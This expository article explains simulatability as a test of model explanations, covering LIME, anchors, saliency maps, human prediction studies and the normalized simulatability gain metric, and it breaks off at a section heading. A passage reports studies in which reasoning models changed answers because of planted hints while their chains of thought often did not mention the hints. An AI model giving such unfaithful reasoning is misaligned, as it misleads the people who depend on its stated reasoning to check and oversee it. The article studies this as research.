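# Simulatability: judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict a model

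## What an explanation of a model is, and why prediction is a test of it

Simulatability is how accurately an observer, either a person or another AI system, can predict an AI model's outputs. Researchers also use it to judge explanations of models. By this standard, an explanation is better the more it improves people's predictions of the model's outputs.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test on a program that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The program labelled one sentence, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive. Participants saw the sentence and its label, then had to predict the label for an edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Three of six answers were right. Participants then answered again after seeing an explanation of the first label. Some saw a list of weighted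 words, in which "funny" and "moment" counted towards a positive label and "sucks" counted against it. Others saw an older review that the program matched with this one: "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." With explanations, five of six answers were right. The program had labelled the edited sentence positive too, as the word list would suggest, since the edit kept "funny" and "moment" and replaced "sucks" with a milder negative word.

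Six answers are far too few to support a conclusion, so experiments like this report a 95% confidence interval with each result. This is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the experiment were repeated many times. If the interval for a change in accuracy includes zero, the data are compatible with the explanation having made no difference.

The film-review program is a model. In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, or parameters, an algorithm has adjusted to fit a set of examples. This one takes a sentence as its input and returns a label as its output. Because it picks the label from a fixed list, it is called a classifier. It learned from a collection of 10,662 review excerpts and labelled about 81% of its test sentences correctly. Anyone predicting the classifier has to predict its mistakes as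 well, so participants had to set aside their own view of whether a review was favourable.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that show how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Some models hardly need this. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete three-rule model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can work out from these rules that the model predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk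 score that is widely used in American courts and draws on more than 130 factors.

Nobody can do that with the parameters of a large neural network, so researchers produce explanations after the fact, or "post hoc". Rudin distrusts this practice because a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and people could use it instead. A post-hoc explanation can also match the model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. Criminal history and age correlate with race in the arrest data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most outputs of a model that never uses race.

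Rudin's remedy is to build models that are readable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept the distinction between such models and those explained afterwards, but argue that a claim that a model is readable needs the same testing as any later explanation. Their example is attention, a component of many language-processing networks that gives each word a numerical weight. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the reasons for the output.

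### Kinds of explanation

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes words from an input at random, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the variants nearest the original counting most. The product is a short list of weights that holds only in the neighbourhood of that one input. For a review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", Hase and Bansal's participants saw these figures:

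| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| look | 0.15 |
| best | 0.10 |
| teenagers | −0.08 |
| they | −0.12 |
| cynical | −0.18 |
| Baseline | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.41 |

The total is below one half, which matches the classifier's negative prediction, although the review's true label was positive. The weight on "they" suggests that a classifier can rely on words a critic would not pick.

Such lists don't indicate which other inputs they apply to. A person who sees a positive weight on "not" in a sentence containing "not bad" may expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" too. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore uses if-then rules. An anchor is a set of words (or other features) that, when kept in place, leaves the model's output unchanged for at least 95% of variants of the rest of the input. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", and the output is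 positive. The rule applies only to inputs that contain both words.

Prototype explanations compare an input to known cases. *This Looks Like That* (2018) applied the idea to parts of images, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a typical example in which a model classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like that of a known one. The comparison is part of how the model classifies. In Hase and Bansal's version for text, the model gives the input the label of the closest prototype.

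A decision boundary separates inputs that receive one label from those that receive another, and an explanation can show a path across it. Hase and Bansal's method changes the input one edit at a time until the output flips. In one example, the model labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", negative. Rudin gives a similar example, in which a rejected loan applicant learns that they would have been approved with $1,000 less debt.

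Saliency maps mark the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that matter most to the output. Many measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Rudin objects that a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not what it does with them. She gives an example in which two maps of the same dog photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same.

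The remaining two kinds are written in ordinary prose and are used mostly with language models, which are systems that generate text. A written rationale gives reasons for an output in free text. For example, when asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, one system studied in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) wrote "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a rationale can include information from outside the input, and that a model may generate it before, after or together with the answer. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to improve the answers, and how well it explains them is a separate question.

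### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process the model used to reach its output. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something.

Ribeiro and colleagues built a case where they knew in advance why a classifier gave its outputs. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like. A faithful explanation therefore had to point to the snow, and one that cited the muzzle and ears would have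 been plausible but unfaithful. The researchers showed LIME's explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 before seeing the explanations to 25 afterwards, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

With language models the true reason is harder to know, but experimenters can plant one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, adds a line above a multiple-choice question that attributes an option the model had not chosen before to a Stanford professor, then analyzes the cases where the model switches to that option. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted six kinds of hint in 498 questions for 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time,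 depending on the model. If the professor's line changed the answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention it, a reader would naturally expect the model to give the same answer without the line, and would be wrong.

Researchers dispute how much unfaithfulness such figures reveal. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Sun describes how this could happen when a model with a limited reasoning budget may write an incomplete account. Such an omission would still leave the reader unable to predict what the model would do if the hint were removed.

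### Ratings and predictions

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people what they think of an explanation, the easiest way to evaluate it, measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

A saliency map can look sensible even when it does not depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed whatever the classifiers had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods, such as plain gradients, produced different maps, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, did not change. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using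 a trained model. Outlines tend to fall on the object in the picture, so a viewer could easily find such a map sensible.

Written rationales are often evaluated by comparing them with explanations that people have written, but this has the same defect. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that answers B when the correct answer is A. An explanation supporting A will look more like the human one and score higher, even though the model did not answer A.

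An experimenter can check a prediction by running the model. In the husky example, someone who believes the classifier relies on muzzles and ears will predict "husky" for a husky in the snow. The classifier will output "wolf", so the prediction will be wrong however much that person liked the explanation. In their paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues make prediction the criterion of understanding, since people who keep thinking they know what a model will do, and keep being mistaken, can hardly claim to understand it. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed prediction as a formal test in 2017, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) takes its definition from them. The test item is either a given input (forward simulation) or an altered version of one already seen (counterfactual simulation). One weakness of the test is that people can sometimes predict correctly from an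 unfaithful explanation. But an explanation can't pass just because people approve of it. Hase and Bansal also had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct predictions.

The sentence about the bittersweet film shows an explanation failing in a way that people could overlook when rating it. The edit changed the sentence to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," and the verdict changed to negative. The anchor for the original verdict was the single word "bittersweet", which sounds reasonable for a favourable review, but the edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied. LIME's five words included all three that the edit changed, each with a weight smaller than 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, so the list gave people no reason to expect a different verdict. Participants who were given explanations answered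 correctly 7 times out of 13.

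## Simulatability of the model itself, and how size limits it

People can predict a model with the help of an explanation, or they can be given the model itself and work out its output, as anyone can do with Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest. How well the second approach works depends on how much calculation it takes.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

The usual definition comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a critique of researchers who called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable time", step through every calculation that produces the output. This is a stricter requirement than being able to predict the output correctly by any means.

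Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. Lipton distinguishes it from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to make sense on its own. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions, is decomposable when each question can be stated in plain language, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton warns that these weights, though they can look just as clear, depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

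Algorithmic transparency, the remaining kind, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, but Lipton could point to no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton adds that people have none of the three kinds of transparency.

Some later work, such as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), defines a simulatable model as one that is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but Lipton's definitions don't require this. A model can be simulatable even when nobody knows what its parts mean, because someone can correctly multiply and add inputs labelled only *a* to *e*.

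Lipton leaves "reasonable" undefined, but argues that human capacity is so limited that plausible definitions would differ by only several orders of magnitude. Simulatability also has no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes this and tests it with multiple-choice questions about what a formula will output. The number of questions in a decision tree can grow much faster than the number any one input passes through, so Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

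So no family of models is simulatable by nature. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Models meant to be readable vary enormously in size. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compared methods that approximate a large model with a simpler one, and the simpler models ranged from three or four decisions to 671. Researchers who want a simulatable tree therefore cap its depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does. Linear models need a limit too. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) found that people did little better than guessing when they tried to predict how a linear classifier would label hotel reviews.

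### Counting the steps

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a linear model that is small enough to run by hand. It estimates the price of a New York apartment in dollars:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, the answer is 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = 840,000. The calculation takes two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction.

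Each feature in a linear rule adds a multiplication and an addition, so a rule with three features takes six steps and a rule with thirty takes sixty. If a person gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the answer wrong, they will run the three-feature rule correctly about 94% of the time and the thirty-feature rule about 55% of the time. The drop in accuracy would be smaller if the output is a label rather than a price, because many mistakes would leave the label unchanged.

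A neural network can take fewer steps than that. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) turned some small networks into worksheets that people could fill in. One has two inputs and seven units, small calculations that feed into one another. Each of the first six units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and replaces a negative total with zero. The last unit does the same, except that it keeps a negative total. The table compares this network with the two linear rules and a tree in which every input passes through ten yes-or-no questions. It leaves out the step that turns a final total into a label.

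| Model | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Steps per prediction | Size of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, 3 features | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 numbers |
| Linear rule, 30 features | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 31 numbers |
| Neural network, 2 inputs | 18 | 18 | 6 | 42 | 25 numbers |
| Decision tree, depth 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,023 questions |

The network is smaller than the thirty-feature rule and takes less work to run on one input, which is the comparison Lipton had in mind. Of the last three models, the tree is the easiest to run on one input, although it is too large for anyone to hold in mind all at once.

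### What the model allows and what an explanation adds

How easily people can predict a model is different from how much an explanation helps them predict it. The simulatability gain from an explanation is people's accuracy with it minus their baseline accuracy without it. If people can already predict 95% of a spam filter's labels, an explanation can add at most five percentage points. An explanation that raises their accuracy on another model from 50% to 65% adds fifteen points, but that model is still far harder to predict than the filter.

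Researchers can't distinguish these without a baseline. Hase and Bansal say their experiments were the first to fully isolate what explanations contribute. A model as small as the apartment formula can serve as its own explanation, and researchers can measure how much it helps people predict the output by showing the weights to some people and hiding them from others.

People can also predict models that they could never step through. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how it worked, and then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants did best when the algorithm ranked posts by a single concept that came readily to mind and that people applied much as the algorithm did. When one of these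 conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance. Participants could predict some algorithms that ran on large language models but could not predict some that only counted certain terms.

Popowski and colleagues conclude that how well people predict an algorithm depends on how simple its behaviour is to them, rather than how simple it is to compute. On their account, Lipton's kind of simulatability is only one way to reach accurate predictions. A high score on a prediction test therefore doesn't establish that people have followed the computation.

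One obvious remedy for a model that is too large to step through is to simplify it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) did this with equations for financial decisions, dropping weak terms and then turning the rest into scorecards and simple tallies. Dropping weak terms did almost no harm. But a simpler rule could still classify cases well without reproducing the original equation's outputs. Anyone who learned that rule would then be predicting a different model. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, someone who applies the simple rule perfectly will predict the original correctly 90% of the time.

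### Accuracy, time and satisfaction

The apartment study found that a model's size had a large effect on how well people could predict its estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for their first experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some participants saw a model that used two features, bathrooms and square footage, while others saw one that used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of the people shown each model saw its weights, and the other half saw only its estimates, which made four groups. A fifth group saw no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded estimate, so that any difference between the groups would come from how the model was presented.

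After ten practice apartments, the participants guessed what the model would estimate for twelve new ones. Their error was the difference in dollars between their guess and the model's estimate. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights had the smallest error. People who saw the eight-feature model with its weights had the largest, and did worse than people who saw the same model with its weights hidden. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

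Seeing the weights helped people predict the two-feature model but made them worse at predicting the eight-feature one. The researchers had predicted that people would do best with the small, visible model, but they noticed the poor result for the large, visible one only when they went back over the data. That result did appear in both experiments. By the count used above, the eight-feature model takes sixteen steps to work through. People who couldn't see its weights had only the practice apartments to go on, and these apparently helped more than a display that people were unable or unwilling to work through.

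Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, got a different result with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. To stop people from relying on what they already knew, the researchers wrote rules about the food preferences and medicines of aliens. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter it.

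Across six experiments the researchers varied the rules in three ways:

- They changed the length, with two, five or ten lines and two or five terms in each result.
- They introduced one, three or five new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Some versions gave each concept a name, and others spelled it out every time.
- They repeated the same conditions in between two and five lines.

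None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but several affected how long people took to answer. Each new concept added about six seconds to a correct answer, and each extra line about one second. Repeating conditions made no clear difference. Naming a concept slowed people down by about 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 in the medical one. Lage and colleagues suggest that a named concept may force readers to look in two places instead of one. Participants also rated the rules as harder to use when there were more lines, terms or new concepts. The pay may partly explain these ratings, since workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

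The design helps explain why accuracy held up. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because they excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. They told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, time pressure had greatly reduced accuracy. Capable people with enough time can apparently handle extra complexity by working more slowly. Participants in the apartment study received a flat fee and had to do arithmetic with large numbers, so many may have settled for a rough guess.

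Slack and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately 1,000 people could run a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear rule whose total is converted to a probability) and a small neural network. They analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried throughout. The input variables were named with letters, so background knowledge didn't help. The tree came as a diagram, and the other two models came as worksheets with a blank for every intermediate result. Participants worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then had to give its answer after a small change to that input, without blanks for a new calculation.

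| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These figures are low for tasks in which participants could see the whole model. If everyone who failed to complete the logistic regression worksheet guessed, only about 27% of people completed it correctly. Participants did no better than chance on changed inputs to the neural network. The difference between logistic regression and the network on original inputs was not statistically significant, perhaps because the worksheets looked so alike.

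The researchers also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. These include steps like fetching a value from memory, so the totals are higher than the ones above. In one of their trees, an input that went down five levels took 17 operations, and one that went down ten took 32. People took longer when a model needed more operations, and some needed over half an hour for a neural network. According to the abstract, accuracy fell as operations rose, but the detailed results show a clear fall only for trees. The logistic regressions and the networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges didn't overlap. This makes it hard to tell whether people struggled with networks because networks take more operations or for some other reason. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the largest networks needed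 that many.

An earlier study of trees had already pointed to the length of the path. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 end points. The depth of the deepest end point needed to answer a question mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. This favours Lipton's version of simulatability based on the work needed for one prediction, at least for trees that fit on a page.

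Comparisons between formats have been less consistent. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, found that tables worked better than trees or written rules. But Piltaver and colleagues point out that the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats. In another 2011 study, by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, 50 students rated trees above rules, but the study relied on their opinions rather than their performance.

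In the most recent test, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the outputs of small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The explanation was a simplified copy of the network, either a tree two or three levels deep or a linear rule with three or six weights. The explanation's complexity had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted the outputs. But this doesn't settle how size affects simulatability, because the range was narrow. The trees differed by only one level, and even the six-weight rule had fewer weights than the larger apartment model.

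The type of explanation mattered more, and which type did better depended on the data. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the network's outputs, against 65.6% for people who could see the weights. When the tree was hidden, the people who had used it predicted 63.9%. They could remember parts of the tree from other trials, so this drop of about 15 points isn't a clean measure of how much seeing it helped. People who had learned from weights did about as well with the weights hidden as with them visible, and for wine they did better from memory than people who had learned from a tree (72.3% against 63.9%). The simplified copies agreed with the network on 90% of the items, so even in the best case people scored well below what they would have by applying the tree exactly.

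One reason may be that people use the weights in different ways. In interviews with 24 students, some did rough sums when given a list of weights, while others judged which attributes mattered without calculating. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of these strategies and fitted it to the answers of the 340 participants. In the fitted model, rough sums gave 48.1% accuracy on wine and judgement without sums gave 73.3%. On mushrooms, where the numbers are smaller and easier to add, rough sums did better. A count of steps is therefore an incomplete measure of simulatability, because it treats every multiplication as equally hard and assumes that people will do it.

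### Whether visible weights help people catch mistakes

One reason to want a model that people can follow is that they might notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with the last two apartments in their first experiment. Because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom and ignores the number of bedrooms, it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. One test case was an invented apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula values at $1,516,000. Participants saw the model's estimate and then gave their own.

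In both experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who couldn't. The other test case was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the formula gives $1,190,000. For this apartment, seeing the weights made no significant difference in either experiment to how far people ended up from the model's estimate, although people who saw them ended up further from the sale price.

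Visible weights didn't help people use the model better on ordinary apartments either. Participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had adopted the model's estimates. Those who saw the two-feature formula predicted these estimates best but followed them no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights.

The researchers offer two explanations for the missed mistakes. The numbers on display may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People had also just guessed the model's estimate, and that guess may have anchored their own estimate. Participants who couldn't see the model's weights predicted it less accurately and corrected it more. They tended to guess too low on the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

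In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they learned that there was a model. Visible weights then made no significant difference to how far they corrected it. In the fourth, 800 people skipped the step of guessing the model's estimate. Visible weights again made them less likely to correct the model, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain the effect. Half of these people also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, visible weights no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that the weights draw attention away from the apartment, although the researchers didn't measure attention directly.

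All four experiments used members of the public and one kind of linear model, and experts might do better with the same display. The weights did help the researchers find the model's mistakes, though unlike the participants, they had set out to look for errors. They designed the odd apartments by reading the formula, seeing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and working out which inputs would make the model fail. They note that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see.

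## Forward and counterfactual simulation tests

The apartment researchers' search for odd test cases resembles a task that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that researchers were judging interpretability largely by intuition, and proposed ways to measure it, from trials with experts doing their real work to simpler tasks that anyone could do. They reported no experiments of their own.

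In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and has to say what to change in the input to get a different one.

In most later counterfactual simulation tests, the experimenter edits the input and people predict the model's output, rather than making the edit themselves. Hase and Bansal made this change because asking people to invent edits is hard to do on a large scale. It also changes what people need to know. For example, one of Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest is that anyone with more than three prior offences will be arrested. Someone who remembers only this rule can turn any "no arrest" prediction into "arrest" by adding offences, but the rule may not help them predict the output when the experimenter changes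 the age in the input.

In both tests, a simulator, which can be a person or an AI model, predicts the outputs of the explained model.

### The forward test

As Doshi-Velez and Kim described forward simulation, people see an explanation of the very output they have to predict. This can give the answer away, as the total at the end of a LIME list does. Hase and Bansal therefore had people learn from one set of inputs and tested them on another:

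1. Participants studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They put these examples away and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each output.
4. They put the examples away again and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs.

Participants never saw an explanation of a test item. Accuracy at step 2 is the baseline, and Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement at step 4 to the explanations, although practice might also help.

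This procedure tests memory as well as understanding, and some participants reported struggling to retain what they had learned. AI simulators can refer back to the examples. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a prompt that described the task and listed learning examples, each with the explained model's output and an explanation. The simulator then had to label a new text that came without an explanation. For the baseline, they used a matching prompt without the explanations.

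### The counterfactual test

In the test with the edited film reviews, participants made each prediction twice, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Both times they could see the original input's true label. The experimenters withheld the model's output for the edited version and any explanation of that output. Half of the edits left the output unchanged, so someone who always repeated the original output would score about 50%. Participants had to answer every item. If people can skip items, an explanation that applies to very few inputs can get a high score.

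With language models, the edit can be any change to a prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from models' responses to prompts, most of them from real user conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma model explained code that generates random numbers and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. The proposed edit renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The simulator had to estimate the probability that an edit like this would change how often the model made the mistake.

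A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version. Gemma made the mistake in 26 responses with the original names and in one with the new names. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the rate at which the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15 points. They did not let simulators try out edits or alter the model's internal workings, because a simulator could then run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

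Predictions of a numerical output need a different scoring method. The apartment study measured the error in dollars. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a coarser measure, in which the simulator predicts whether an edit will raise the output by more than 5%, lower it by more than 5%, or do neither.

### What each test can show

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish knowing a model's general patterns from knowing the reasons for a specific decision. General patterns matter more to someone looking for bias across many decisions, while a rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for that rejection.

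A forward test with separate learning and test items checks whether the simulator understands the model's behavior in general. The simulator must use explanations of some outputs to predict how the model will treat other inputs, which may have little in common with the ones explained. An accurate explanation of one decision may not help with this. For example, the anchor "bittersweet" applies only to reviews that contain the word.

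A counterfactual test checks whether a person understands what drives one decision. Someone who has noticed that the film-review classifier is usually right could predict its labels well on ordinary new reviews without knowing whether replacing "bittersweet" would change a particular label. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to argue about how much small changes in the client's details would change the score, which requires knowing how the model treats that one case.

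An explanation can do well on one test and not on the other. Hase and Bansal's prototype explanations improved accuracy in the counterfactual test but showed no benefit in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that such explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input.

### Accuracy, gain and normalized gain

Both tests can use the same measures:

accuracy = predictions that match the explained model's output ÷ all predictions

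simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − baseline accuracy

normalized simulatability gain (NSG) = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NSG, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain to account for high baselines like the spam filter's.

Suppose a simulator gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. The simulator got 30 predictions wrong without explanations, so the largest possible gain was 0.30 and the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. The table shows the same gain at three baselines.

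| Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | NSG | NSG with one more correct prediction in 100 | Lowest possible NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 9 points | 0.18 | 0.20 | −1.0 |
| 70% | 79% | 9 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | −2.3 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points | 0.90 | 1.00 | −9.0 |

When baseline accuracy is close to 100%, a few predictions can change the NSG a lot. If accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, the NSG is 0.30, the same as in the worked example. If three more of the 100 predictions with explanations had been right, it would be 0.60, and if three more had been wrong, it would be zero. At a baseline of 100%, the NSG is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

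NSG uses the same formula as normalized gain, which physics teachers have used since 1998 to compare how much students learn in different courses. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) analysed the scores of 4,551 students and found that normalized gain favoured groups with high starting scores. Richard Hake, who introduced the measure, had argued that it allowed fair comparisons between classes that started with different levels of knowledge. The paper also cites a study in which men appeared to learn more than women only when the researchers used normalized gain. NSG could distort comparisons in the same way when some models are easier than others to predict without explanations. It is safer to report prediction accuracy with and without explanations alongside NSG, as Mayne and colleagues do.

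An NSG of 1 may also be impossible, because nobody can predict every answer from a model that responds differently to the same question at different times. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an ideal simulator, which always predicts the model's most likely answer, would have an NSG of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B.

### Why the baseline matters

Simulators can often predict a model without explanations, so researchers who don't measure this baseline could credit explanations with accuracy that simulators would have had anyway. Poché and colleagues chose test items so that the explained model was wrong on half of them, which meant that always giving the true label would score 50%. They gave some simulators only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. These simulators had seen none of the model's outputs, yet they scored above 70% on several datasets.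 To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes.

The measured gain also depends on what the baseline includes. In their main experiment, Mayne and colleagues showed simulators the original question and the model's answer in both conditions, and added the explanation in only one. They also tried a second baseline, in which simulators saw only the new question. The gain over that baseline combines what simulators learn from the answer with what they learn from the explanation. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest NSG of all 18 models in the main experiment, but the highest in its family against the second baseline. It gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer already helped simulators a great deal.

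The gain also depends on the simulator. In the same study, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Normalizing doesn't remove the difference, since the NSG is 0.34 for Qwen and 0.23 for Gemini. Readers can directly compare explanations from two studies only if the studies used similar simulators.

A negative gain means that simulators predicted less accurately with the explanations than without them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* describes one explanation that made a prediction worse. An AI simulator had to predict how a model would answer when asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, a 14th-century Mongol emperor. Without an explanation, it correctly predicted "El Temür". After seeing a chain of thought about how El Temür had supposedly poisoned another man, Kusala, it instead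 predicted that the model would give no answer.

The gain is a net figure, so it can hide cases like this. Explanations that correct 15 predictions in 100 and make six others wrong produce the same nine-point gain as explanations that correct nine and make none wrong.

A negative result can also be due to chance. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points with prototype explanations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 7. Mayne and colleagues found a clearer negative result when Gemma 3 12B explained its choices in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The NSG was −0.30, with an interval from −0.45 to −0.17, so these explanations misled simulators on average.

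### Choosing the counterfactual inputs

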